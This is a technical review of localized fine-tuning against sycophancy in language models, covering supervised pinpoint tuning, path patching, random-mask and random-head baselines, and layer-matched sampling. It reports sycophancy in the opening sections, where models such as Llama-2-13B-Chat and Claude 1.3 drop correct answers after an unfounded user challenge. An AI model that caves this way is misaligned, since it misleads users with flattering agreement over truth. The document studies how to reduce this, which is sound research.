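# Random and budget-matched baselines for localized fine-tuning against sycophancy

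## Localized tuning against sycophancy and what a random comparison tests

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give up or bend a correct answer to agree with the user. Developers mostly fight it with fine-tuning, training a finished model a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. In localized fine-tuning, researchers train only a small part of the model and freeze everything else. They pick that part using an interpretability method, a technique for working out what the internal parts of a model do. This line of work began with *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), in which Chen, Huang and colleagues introduced supervised pinpoint tuning (SPT) and applied it to a few dozen of the model components called attention heads.

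An improvement after localized tuning does not show that the choice of components mattered, because training almost any modest part of the network on the same examples might have worked as well. The natural check is to train a random set of components of the same kind and number, on the same data and for as long, and compare how much each set improves the model.

### Scoring sycophancy

Chen and colleagues print an exchange in which a user asks Llama-2-13B-Chat, an open model from Meta, which mountain is the highest in the world. The model answers Mount Everest, at 8,848 metres. The user responds, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replies that it may have made "a tiny mistake" and names Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador instead, at 6,310 metres. This change is sycophantic because the user gave no reason to doubt the first answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and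 colleagues, 2026) likewise calls a model sycophantic when it drops a correct answer because of the pushback itself rather than any new evidence in it.

The challenge comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants with it. One, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They traced part of the problem to human feedback, since people comparing answers sometimes prefer a well-written agreeable one to a correct one.

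Chen and colleagues took two scores from this test, both based only on the questions that the model answered correctly before the challenge. Confidence is the share of those questions on which the model then does not say it was wrong, as judged by a second language model that reads the dialogue. Despite the name, it does not measure how sure the model is. Truthfulness is the share on which the model keeps its correct answer. Before any tuning, Llama-2-13B-Chat got 2,393 questions right and then abandoned 1,941 of those answers, for a truthfulness of 18.9%. Its confidence was 0.08%. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports a sycophancy rate, the share of correct first answers that turn incorrect, which is 100% minus truthfulness.

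A model can apologise without changing its answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, ran the challenge on newer open models and found that one, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. Fine-tuning could therefore raise the confidence score just by teaching a model to stop apologising, so truthfulness is the more important score.

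Neither score can separate a model that has become less sycophantic from one that has become stubborn. A model that never revised anything would get full marks on both. Lee's remedy is to report the correction rate as well, the share of wrong first answers that the model puts right after the challenge. If *a* is accuracy before the challenge, *c* the correction rate and *k* the cave rate (the share of right answers dropped), accuracy changes by

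Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

With a reply limit of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 66.0% before the challenge, a correction rate of 43.2% and a cave rate of 13.6%, so the challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 points. With a 96-token limit, the correction rate was only 12.3% and the gain disappeared. The wording of the challenge can matter even more. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an alternative answer in the objection raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 points. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a gap between two tuned models means little unless both were tested with the same script and reply limit.

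### What there is to train

These models are transformers. They split text into tokens and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

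Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head has four weight matrices: the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it reads from, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result back into the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes how this works in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so the stream goes from *x* to *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*). Llama-2-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads, 1,600 in all. Because the outputs add, a researcher can replace one head's output or train its matrices without changing the other heads' matrices.

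The other half of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, then projects the result back down. Many recent models do this with three matrices called the up, gate and down projections, and each neuron has its own slice of all three.

Fine-tuning adjusts weights by gradient descent. The training program compares the model's output with the desired text, computes the direction in which changing each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight a small step that way. Freezing a weight means skipping this step for it. The model still uses frozen weights in every computation, so a change to one trained head affects every later layer, and training fits that head to the frozen parts of the model.

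### Supervised pinpoint tuning

In SPT, Chen and colleagues first rank the heads using path patching, which Wang and colleagues devised to trace how GPT-2 small decides which of two names should complete a sentence. The method needs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Here the reference prompt ends with the user saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and its counterpart has "I do think that's right" in the same place. They run the model on both prompts and record every head's output. Then they rerun the reference prompt, replacing one head's output at the last token with its output from the counterpart and holding all other heads at their reference outputs. Any change in the prediction therefore comes from that head directly, through the residual stream and the MLPs, and not through later heads.

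To measure the change, Chen and colleagues took the logits *y* for the first token of a sycophantic reply ("Apologies") and of a firm one ("Yes"), and normalized them:

F(*y*) = *y*(sycophantic) / [*y*(sycophantic) + *y*(firm)].

The ratio behaves like a share as long as both values are positive. A head's score is the relative change in F that the swap causes, averaged over all the prompt pairs:

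*s* = [F(patched) − F(reference)] / F(reference).

If F were 0.80 before the swap and 0.76 after it, the head would score −0.05. Effects of that size are rare. Patching head 35 of layer 31 in Llama-2-13B cut F by 5.1%, but only about 4% of heads had a noticeable influence.

The score covers only the choice between two opening words, so it is direct evidence of whether the model apologises but indirect evidence of whether it keeps its answer. It also assesses each head separately, in the untuned model.

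The researchers then run a knockout test. They disable the heads in order of rank, replacing each one's output with its average over the counterpart prompts, and check whether the behaviour fades. In Llama-2-13B, the apology rate fell from 100% to 18% as they disabled more of the top heads. Using averages is less disruptive than using zeros, because later parts of the network may depend on a head's typical output; Wang and colleagues tried zeros and got noisy results. They also found a problem that affects any knockout test. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over only when the usual heads are disabled, so a head can seem inactive in one test but matter in another.

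The last step is to keep the top K heads and train them. Chen and colleagues chose 64 heads for Llama-2-13B after a sweep over K, then scaled the number to 32 for models of about 7 billion weights and 192 for the largest. In each chosen head of Llama-2-13B, they trained the query, key, value and output matrices, a total of 168 million of the model's 13 billion weights. They trained only the query and output matrices in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, because those models share keys and values among groups of heads. The training dialogues included some in which the assistant kept a correct answer after being challenged and others in which it admitted that its answer was wrong. The second kind gives some protection against training the model to defend every answer.

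Later researchers have chosen components in other ways. Genadi and colleagues ranked heads by how well a linear probe, a simple classifier, could detect sycophancy in each head's output, then steered the heads without fine-tuning the model. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, and tuned about 3% of the MLP neurons. These methods do not obviously locate sycophancy in the same place. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists studies that place it in attention heads, in steering directions and in late layers where the user's opinion overrides knowledge stored in the model.

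### Three claims that need different comparisons

Reports of localized tuning tend to conflate three claims. The sufficiency claim is that training a few components is enough to reduce sycophancy. The selection claim is that the chosen components are better to train than others of the same kind. The sparing claim is that choosing those components is what protects the model's other abilities, such as arithmetic or writing code.

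The main comparison in Chen and colleagues' paper is between SPT and full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. SPT reduced sycophancy about as well or better, which is good evidence for sufficiency but no evidence for selection. Both runs trained the chosen heads, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened with a different 64 heads.

SPT seems to preserve the model's other abilities better than full fine-tuning does. Full fine-tuning lowered Llama-2-13B's score on a test of school arithmetic by more than eight points, while SPT did not lower it. But the two runs differ in how many weights were trained as well as which ones, so the choice of heads may not explain the result. Training 64 randomly chosen heads would also involve 168 million weights and leave almost 99% of the model untouched. If that preserved the arithmetic score just as well, the small number of trained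 weights would explain SPT's advantage.

Tuning only a small part of a model can still harm its performance on other prompts. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, re-implemented SPT on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and tuned 32 of its 576 heads on true/false questions. Tuning a few heads again reduced sycophancy, and the rate at which a user's stated view flipped the model's answer fell from 24% to 3%. But when the prompt also asked for a predicted percentage, the tuned model's accuracy on 100 test questions was 12 points lower than the original's with the user's view present and 15 points lower without it. Tuning all the heads on the same 1,600 examples improved accuracy under both prompts.

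Mytsyk and colleagues attribute the failure to tuning only 32 heads on a single instruction format. That may be right, but the cause could also be those particular heads or the learning rate, which was twice as high as in the wider run. Training 32 random heads under the same settings would have shown whether the choice of heads was to blame. They used random heads only in a knockout test, where their measure of sycophantic output was 0.43 with the selected heads disabled and 0.59 with 32 random heads disabled. This supports the ranking as an account of where the untuned model's behaviour comes from, but it doesn't show which heads are best to train.

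Comparing the selected heads with a random set of equal size tests both selection and sparing. The random baseline trains the same four matrices in each of 64 randomly drawn heads, with the same dialogues, number of steps and evaluation. It should be repeated with fresh draws, since one draw may be lucky. The runs then differ only in which heads they train, so higher truthfulness from the selected heads would support selection. To support sparing, the selected heads must do better on arithmetic and coding at a similar level of truthfulness, because a model that has learned little from tuning will usually have kept most of its other abilities.

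The two results need not agree. Tuning random heads might match tuning the selected ones on sycophancy but do more damage elsewhere, in which case the interpretability work would still have been useful. Random heads might also learn less and do no more harm, in which case the ranking would only be a way to get more out of a small budget.

Evidence is mixed on whether tuning works better on the components that localization methods select. *LACUNA* (2026), which presents a testbed for unlearning (making a model forget chosen material), cites earlier work, including a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, in which success at editing or unlearning did not depend on changing the parameters that localization methods had picked. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that applications in unlearning and knowledge editing report much better results with localized components than with random ones, contrary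 to its own finding in other post-training. Its explanation is that training rearranges the circuits behind skills that depend on attention heads, so a selection made before training, like SPT's selection of attention heads, goes out of date.

Chen and colleagues trained 64 randomly chosen heads, repeating the experiment five times. Puzzlingly, this gave about four fifths of the improvement they got from training the 64 top-ranked heads.

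## Why randomly chosen parameters often train well

Other work on fine-tuning makes the four-fifths figure less puzzling. In several settings, researchers have trained a small random subset of a language model's weights and got nearly the same scores as from training all of them. A random subset is therefore a strong baseline, and a selection method has to beat it by enough to justify the work of selecting. The strength of this baseline depends on the task, the number of trainable weights and how they are spread through the model.

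### Random masks in supervised fine-tuning

Random masking trains a random subset of individual weights and freezes the rest. It mostly served as a weak baseline until Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, found that it could match standard methods. They made a Bernoulli draw for each weight in the query and value matrices of every attention layer to decide whether to train it. They drew the mask once, before training, and kept it fixed.

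They used three sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and 11 datasets that mostly test language understanding and question answering, with 1,000 training examples from each. For comparison they ran full fine-tuning and LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. These are the average test scores:

| Trainable part | OPT 125M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 13B |
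|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

About 130,000 trainable weights were enough at every model size to keep the average score no more than 0.7 points below full fine-tuning. That is 0.1% of the weights in the smallest model, 0.01% in the middle one and 0.001% in the largest. With a tenth as many trainable weights, the two smaller models lost 1.8 and 3.5 points.

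The averages make sparse masks look somewhat better than they are. They include the Winograd Schema Challenge, where most methods scored close to 63.5 at all three model sizes, so it hardly separates good methods from bad ones. The reading-comprehension test SQuAD is more sensitive. On it, the smallest model scored 62.4 with full fine-tuning and 41.9 with the 0.001% mask, while the largest scored 87.3 and 86.0. The averages also leave out the untuned models, so they show that the final scores were similar, but not what share of the improvement the random masks recovered.

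Random masks train well only with a suitable learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Full fine-tuning of the 13-billion-weight model worked best at rates around 0.00001 or below on most datasets. The 0.001% mask needed a rate of 0.1 on nine of the 11, and at that rate the standard methods quickly diverged. Using the same learning rate for every method would have made random masks look ineffective, which may explain their poor reputation. A fair budget has to include a separate learning-rate search for each kind of parameter set.

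Xu and Zhang repeated the test on Llama-2-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the main SPT experiments. On three of four datasets, the 0.001% mask came within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning or beat it. On the fourth, which tests whether one sentence implies another, it scored 2.9 points lower.

Small random masks can fall behind full fine-tuning when there is more training data. On all 27,300 examples of MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, full fine-tuning of the 1.3-billion-weight model reached 81.2% and the 0.1% mask 80.1%, but the 0.01% mask reached only 74.5% and the 0.001% mask 72.2%. With 1,000 examples, the 0.01% mask had scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because on 67,300 examples of sentiment classification even the sparsest mask was only 0.3 points behind. A small random set of parameters seems to be insufficient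 when the model still has a lot to learn from the data.

Later work on supervised tuning mostly agrees. *SliceFine* (2025) reports that training a random 10% of each weight matrix in RoBERTa, an older language model, worked about as well as training contiguous rows or columns. But its training procedure redraws the mask at intervals, so many more than 10% of the weights change over a run. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a random mask beat LoRA on mathematical reasoning, but a mask chosen using information from a completed full fine-tuning run did better still, so selection can help even when the random baseline is strong.

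### Random masks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Results from this setting at first seemed to be evidence for a special set of weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning and preference training, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

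The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices in every layer. When Mukherjee and colleagues retrained the original model, updating only those weights, the result matched or beat full training. On one set of maths problems, it scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for full training. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

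As with SPT, a comparison with full training supports the sufficiency claim but not the selection claim.

A weight can also stay unchanged even though it receives a gradient during training. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, attribute much of the effect to rounding. Models usually run in a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, typical for reinforcement learning, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction. They found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the 16-bit values were the same afterward.

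Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, but they argue that training also favours particular regions of each model. They examined five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets of weights that the runs changed, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the query matrix in one layer, the average overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance, which indicates a fairly loose preference for particular regions.

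Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested random sets of weights directly in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They drew 20 random masks, each covering 1% of the weights, and trained small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion weights) on maths problems and on sorting names alphabetically. They held the training seed fixed, so that the runs differed in their masks. Nearly all the masks matched or exceeded full training. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, a winning ticket, that can learn the task on its own. Adewuyi and colleagues propose that a pretrained model contains a great many such tickets, and that almost any large enough random set of weights is one.

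The average Jaccard overlap between their masks was about 0.005. This is just what chance predicts. Two random masks that each cover a fraction *p* of the weights share *p*² of them and together cover 2*p* − *p*², so the expected overlap is

J = *p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*) = 0.01 / 1.99 ≈ 0.005.

The number confirms that the draws were independent. The informative result is that sets with so little in common trained equally well.

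Adewuyi and colleagues then drew five masks at each of several smaller sizes. Results stayed close to those of full training down to 0.05% of the weights, about 247,000 in the smaller model. Performance fell sharply at 0.01%, or about 49,000 weights, and was worse again at 0.001%. Results at the smallest sizes also varied widely between draws, so a single draw there would be a poor guide. They attribute this variation to collapse, a breakdown in performance during training, which masked runs were more prone to.

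They conclude that performance depends primarily on how many parameters are trained, not on which ones. But training only the first layer, or only the last, did worse than training a random 1% mask on every combination of model and task they tried, which is a reason to doubt the strong version of that claim. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that performance dropped markedly when they restricted reinforcement learning to principal weights, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. When they trained low-magnitude weights outside that group, the run closely followed full training. A uniform random mask contains both kinds of weights, which may be part of why it is dependable.

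### Fine-tuning may need few directions

One explanation for these results is that a fine-tuning task needs far fewer independent adjustments than the model has weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2020. Instead of training the weights *θ* freely, one writes

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *Pz*,

where *θ*₀ is the pretrained model, *z* is a short list of *m* trainable numbers, and *P* is a fixed random matrix that spreads those numbers over all the weights. The task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest *m* that reaches 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Random masking is a special case in which each number in *z* controls exactly one weight.

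*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme recent result of this kind. Its method, TinyLoRA, uses a few trainable numbers to change all of a model's main weight matrices. Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning was much less efficient, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

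Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward indicates only whether an answer was right, while a written demonstration also contains many incidental details of wording that the model has to learn in supervised training. They also suspect that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mostly had to learn a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Their baselines fit that suspicion, because the same untuned model scored 88% on GSM8K in a second set-up. Part of the 15-point gain in the first set-up may therefore have come from learning the form of answer that scores well on the test.

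Teaching a model to keep a correct answer when the user objects ought to take only a low-dimensional change, because the model needs little new knowledge. It has already given the answer and only has to repeat it. But SPT's training dialogues also include cases where the assistant should admit an error, so the model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones after the same challenge. This is probably harder to learn than always refusing to apologise.

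SPT is also a supervised method, so it needs more trainable parameters than the reinforcement-learning thresholds suggest. Its budget is still generous, because the 168 million weights in 64 heads of Llama-2-13B are over a thousand times the roughly 130,000 that were enough for Xu and Zhang's OPT models.

Low intrinsic dimension can't by itself explain why training a random subset of parameters works, because a task might need only a few adjustments but need them in particular places. The 13 parameters trained in TinyLoRA alter matrices throughout the model, whereas a mask leaves most weights unchanged.

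### Masking flattens the loss

Xu and Zhang offer a second part of the explanation, which concerns the learning rate. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. If the loss curves steeply, a large step overshoots the minimum and training diverges. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describe this curvature, and the largest one limits the learning rate.

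They worked this out for linear regression with *n* examples and many more weights than examples. Let *X* be the matrix of inputs and λ₁ the largest eigenvalue of *XᵀX* after masking. Gradient descent converges from every starting point only if the learning rate *η* satisfies

*η* < 2*n* / λ₁.

When only a random fraction *p* of the weights are trainable, the eigenvalues shrink to roughly *p* times their original values, so a 0.1% mask would permit a learning rate about 1,000 times as high. In the OPT models, too, sparser masks gave a smaller largest eigenvalue, and they led to solutions further from the starting point even though fewer weights had changed. Small learning rates could also reach those solutions with many more passes through the data, so the early failures of random masks were due to slow optimization rather than a lack of capacity.

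The regression model uses plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a version of Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step. Miahi and Belilovsky note that in stable training an Adam step is typically close to the learning rate in size, whatever the size of the gradient. This suggests a simpler explanation for the large learning rates. If only 1% of the weights can move, each has to move about 100 times as far for the same combined effect. Adewuyi and colleagues' learning rates fit this well: 0.000001 for full training, 0.0001 for 1% of the weights and 0.001 for 0.1%. At 0.01% the rule would give 0.01, but they used 0.001 and 0.004, and performance also fell off at this point.

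### How a random subset can cover the useful directions

Adewuyi and colleagues give a geometric argument for why the location of the trainable weights might not matter. Suppose a model has *d* weights, but its behaviour on the task responds to changes in only *r* directions, with *r* far smaller than *d*. Full training produces some movement along each of these directions. Reproducing that movement by training only *k* weights means solving *r* equations with *k* unknowns. This requires *k* to be at least *r* and the chosen weights to affect the directions in sufficiently different ways.

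Take a model with six weights, and let *x*₁ to *x*₆ be the changes that training makes to them. Suppose that behaviour depends on two sums:

A = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + *x*₆

B = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₄ − *x*₅ − *x*₆

Suppose also that the desired behaviour requires A = 6 and B = 2. If all the weights can move, the smallest solution changes each of the first three by 4/3 and each of the last three by 2/3. If only *x*₁ and *x*₄ can move, then *x*₁ = 4 and *x*₄ = 2 gives the same A and B. Each trained weight has to move three times as far because only a third of the weights are available.

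Some subsets fail, such as *x*₁ and *x*₂, which always change A and B by equal amounts, so no values for them give 6 and 2. Six of the 15 possible pairs fail, but only two of the 20 possible sets of three do, and every set of four works. In a large model with the same two sums and half of the weights in each group, a random set of ten would fail about once in 500 draws. This is why *k* should be comfortably larger than *r*, and why random sets become reliable quite suddenly as they grow.

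The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that a few directions account for nearly all of the effect on the model's outputs. The second is that each direction is spread over many weights. Formally, if a direction is written as a unit vector, no entry may exceed *μ*/√*d* for some modest constant *μ*. If B in the example depended on *x*₆ alone, every set without *x*₆ would fail. A random set of three would include *x*₆ half the time, but a random 1% mask of a large model would include a given weight only 1% of the time. Choosing parameters deliberately helps to the extent that this second assumption is false.

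The third assumption is that each update is small. The argument uses a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. This approximation holds only for small changes. Reinforcement learning tends to change these probabilities only slightly at each step because it trains on the model's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this built-in limit, so the argument applies less directly to SPT.

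The evidence for the assumptions is thin. To estimate *r*, Adewuyi and colleagues saved the gradient at each of 150 training steps in one run of the smaller model and found that about 44 directions captured most of the variation. But 150 gradients can span at most 150 directions, so this method can't detect more than that. Adewuyi and colleagues consider it plausible that the directions are spread over many weights in large networks, but they do not measure this.

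They also say that the low rank explains why performance drops when fewer than about 0.01% of the weights are trained, but their analysis puts the threshold much lower. It requires a *k* on the order of *r* log *r*, which is about 170 when *r* is 44, ignoring constants, whereas performance had already fallen sharply at a *k* of 49,000. Perhaps the useful directions change during training, so that a run needs many more than 44 in total, or perhaps some are concentrated in a few weights.

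Optimization could also explain why training fails at small budgets. In the geometric argument, the total length of the update grows by a factor of about √(*d*/*k*), which is 100 when only 0.01% of the weights can move. The assumption of small steps is therefore least likely to hold at the budgets where training fails. Longer updates might also do more damage outside the task. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that random masks cause more forgetting of other skills than full reinforcement learning does, but they did not test this. The claim that localized tuning spares other skills therefore remains open, even if random sets learn the task perfectly well.

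### From scattered weights to attention heads

Neither Xu and Zhang nor Adewuyi and colleagues trained a model against sycophancy, and neither trained random attention heads. The second difference matters because it affects how many heads are trained. Each head in Llama-2-13B has about 2.6 million weights, so a scattered 4% mask over the attention matrices would make roughly 100,000 weights trainable in each of the 1,600 heads. Training 64 randomly chosen whole heads would involve the same total number of weights but leave the other 1,536 heads unchanged.

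In terms of the geometric argument, the weights of one head are not separate draws, because they all act through a single attention pattern and an output of only 128 numbers per token. If avoiding sycophancy required a change in one particular head, a scattered mask would always include some of its weights, whereas a random set of 64 heads would include that head only 4% of the time. Later layers and other heads might compensate, but the scattered-mask results do not show that they would.

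The nearest available evidence comes from a variant in which Xu and Zhang trained whole columns of the weight matrices instead of scattered weights. In the 13-billion-weight model, this lowered the average score only slightly at a budget of 1%, from 75.91 to 74.77, but by 3.7 points at 0.001%. Nearly all of the gap at 1% came from one dataset, CommitmentBank, where the scattered masks' scores varied between 76 and 89 with no clear relation to mask size. The gap at 0.001% extended to several datasets.

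SPT trains about 1.3% of Llama-2-13B, which is a relatively large share in that comparison. But a column in a model of this width has about 5,000 weights, and a head has about 500 times as many. Training a single layer, which is a still larger block, gave poor results. That is a reason for caution about random heads, although 64 of them would normally fall in many different layers.

For methods that select MLP neurons, image models provide a little support. Xu and Zhang applied masks of scattered weights, rather than whole neurons, to the MLP layers of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and tuned it on five image-classification tasks. A 1% mask came within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning on all five. A 0.01% mask was 3.4 points behind on satellite and aerial scenes and 2.3 points behind on photographs of house numbers.

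Adewuyi and colleagues cite one clear failure of random subsets, a 2021 study of lottery tickets in vision networks, where random masks did worse than masks found by careful pruning. The comparison is only loose, because lottery-ticket studies remove the weights outside the mask, while localized fine-tuning keeps them frozen but still in use. A randomly chosen set of heads is therefore trained inside a model that is already capable.

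The thresholds may also differ between model families. All the reinforcement-learning runs with random masks used Qwen2.5. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models generally needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama-3 models to reach the same performance.

A random set of 64 heads should reduce sycophancy substantially, because the budget is large, the model already has the answer, and the rest of the network is intact. It is much less certain that the random set should do nearly as well as the selected one, since that depends on how concentrated the useful changes are in particular heads. Comparing the two at several budgets would reveal more than a single comparison at 64. If most sets of 64 heads are large enough to learn the task, even a well-selected set can do only slightly better than a random one. The difference might be much easier to see with 8 or 16 heads.

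## How to draw random heads, layers and parameter subsets

Random heads can be drawn in several ways. Chen and colleagues drew their 64 random heads from all of Llama-2-13B. They could instead have drawn only from the layers that contain the selected heads, or from heads that attend to the user's challenge about as strongly as the selected heads do. Each procedure matches the random set to the selected set in some respects and leaves the rest to chance. If training the selected set then works better, the reason is either luck or a property that the draw did not match.

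### Whole-model and layer-matched draws

In a whole-model draw, each of the 1,600 heads has the same chance of inclusion, so the random set matches the selected set only in size, not in depth. On average, 16 of the 64 random heads fall in the first ten layers, whereas two of the most influential heads that Chen and colleagues found are in layers 16 and 31. If early heads are poor ones to train against sycophancy, the selected set will outperform the random set even if its heads are no better than their neighbours in the same layers.

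A layer-matched draw takes as many heads from each layer as the selected set has there. Running both kinds of draw makes it possible to split the margin. Let *S* be the improvement in truthfulness from the selected set, *L* the average improvement from layer-matched sets and *W* the average from whole-model sets. Then

*S* − *W* = (*L* − *W*) + (*S* − *L*).

The first bracket is the benefit of training in the right layers, and the second is the benefit of picking the right heads within them. If *S* were 68 points, *L* 64 and *W* 54, the layers would account for 10 points of the 14-point margin and the individual heads for 4. If *S* and *L* were equal, the whole margin would come from the layers, and the ranking would be useful only as a guide to how many heads to train in each layer.

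Pruning deletes weights from a network to make it smaller. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) used three methods to prune image classifiers before training, then shuffled the positions of the remaining weights within each layer. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) gives the example of a method that removes 20% of the weights in one layer and 30% in the next. Shuffling within layers keeps those percentages, but random pruning over the whole network does not.

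The shuffled networks trained as well as the originals. Su and colleagues then used a simple rule to set the percentage of weights for each layer and chose the weights at random. With 90% of its weights removed this way, the network VGG19 reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 93.0% to 93.7% for the three methods. Researchers had earlier compared against random pruning across the whole network, and had credited the choice of weights with an advantage that came from the layer percentages.

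Some pruning methods do pass the test. Su and colleagues found one that works on partly trained networks, and *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports another that clearly beats shuffled versions of its own masks. Pruning is only a loose guide to localized fine-tuning, but the same confusion between layers and individual components can arise in both.

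A layer-matched random set has as many heads in each layer as the selected set, so spreading it evenly over the layers is not enough. In *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked heads over the whole model and trained the top half, while their random baseline took half the heads in every layer. The top half may be concentrated in certain layers, so a difference between the two results could come from which layers were trained rather than from the ranking of heads within them.

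### A layer-matched draw, step by step

1. Fix the selected set before drawing anything, and count its heads in each layer. Call the count for layer *l* *k*ₗ. For SPT on Llama-2-13B, the 40 counts add up to 64.
2. List the eligible heads in each layer: all 40, or the 40 − *k*ₗ that remain after excluding the selected ones.
3. Apply any other filter that the selection method used.
4. Draw *k*ₗ heads from each layer's list, without replacement and with equal chances. Take none from layers that have no selected heads.
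5. Store the random seed and the list of heads. Then train this set from the same original model and with the same procedure as the selected set.
6. Return to step 4 with a new seed for the next draw. Report every draw, including those that train badly.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example. If the selected set has two heads in layer 10, one in layer 15 and one in layer 19, each random set gets the same number of heads from each of those layers.

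Step 3 prevents a hidden difference between the sets. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaces some heads' attention with fixed average patterns, but only where the pattern fits closely enough. It applies the same threshold to the randomly drawn heads. Otherwise, the random set could perform worse because it included heads that the method would have excluded for poor fit.

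Step 6 is necessary because draws can differ widely. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), five layer-matched sets scored between 0.008 and 0.650 on the same steering test.

Drawing random heads is harder in models whose heads share keys and values, because training a random head's key matrix also changes the other heads in its group, which may include selected heads. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) reports this overlap in a study of small sets of heads that match points between two images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, the selected heads belonged to 20 key-value groups, and each of five layer-matched random sets had heads in four to nine of those groups.

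In some models, several attention heads share key and value matrices, so training these matrices for one head also changes the others in its group. Zhang therefore repeated the training comparison with only the query matrices, which belong to single heads. Another solution is to select and draw whole groups. Llama-2-13B does not have this problem because its heads do not share these matrices.

### Whether to exclude the selected heads

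If the selected heads stay in the pool, a whole-model draw of 64 will usually include a few of them. The expected number is

64 × 64 / 1,600 = 2.56,

or 4% of the set. The number varies from draw to draw. About 7% of draws contain none of the selected heads, and about 4% contain six or more.

The two versions measure slightly different things. With the selected heads in the pool, the comparison is with the average head. With them excluded, it is with the rest. If every head made its own separate contribution to the result, the margins would be related by

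margin with exclusion = margin without exclusion × *N* / (*N* − *k*),

where *N* is the number of heads in the pool and *k* the number selected. For 64 heads out of 1,600, the factor is about 1.04, so a margin of 9.6 points would become 10. Either choice is acceptable here.

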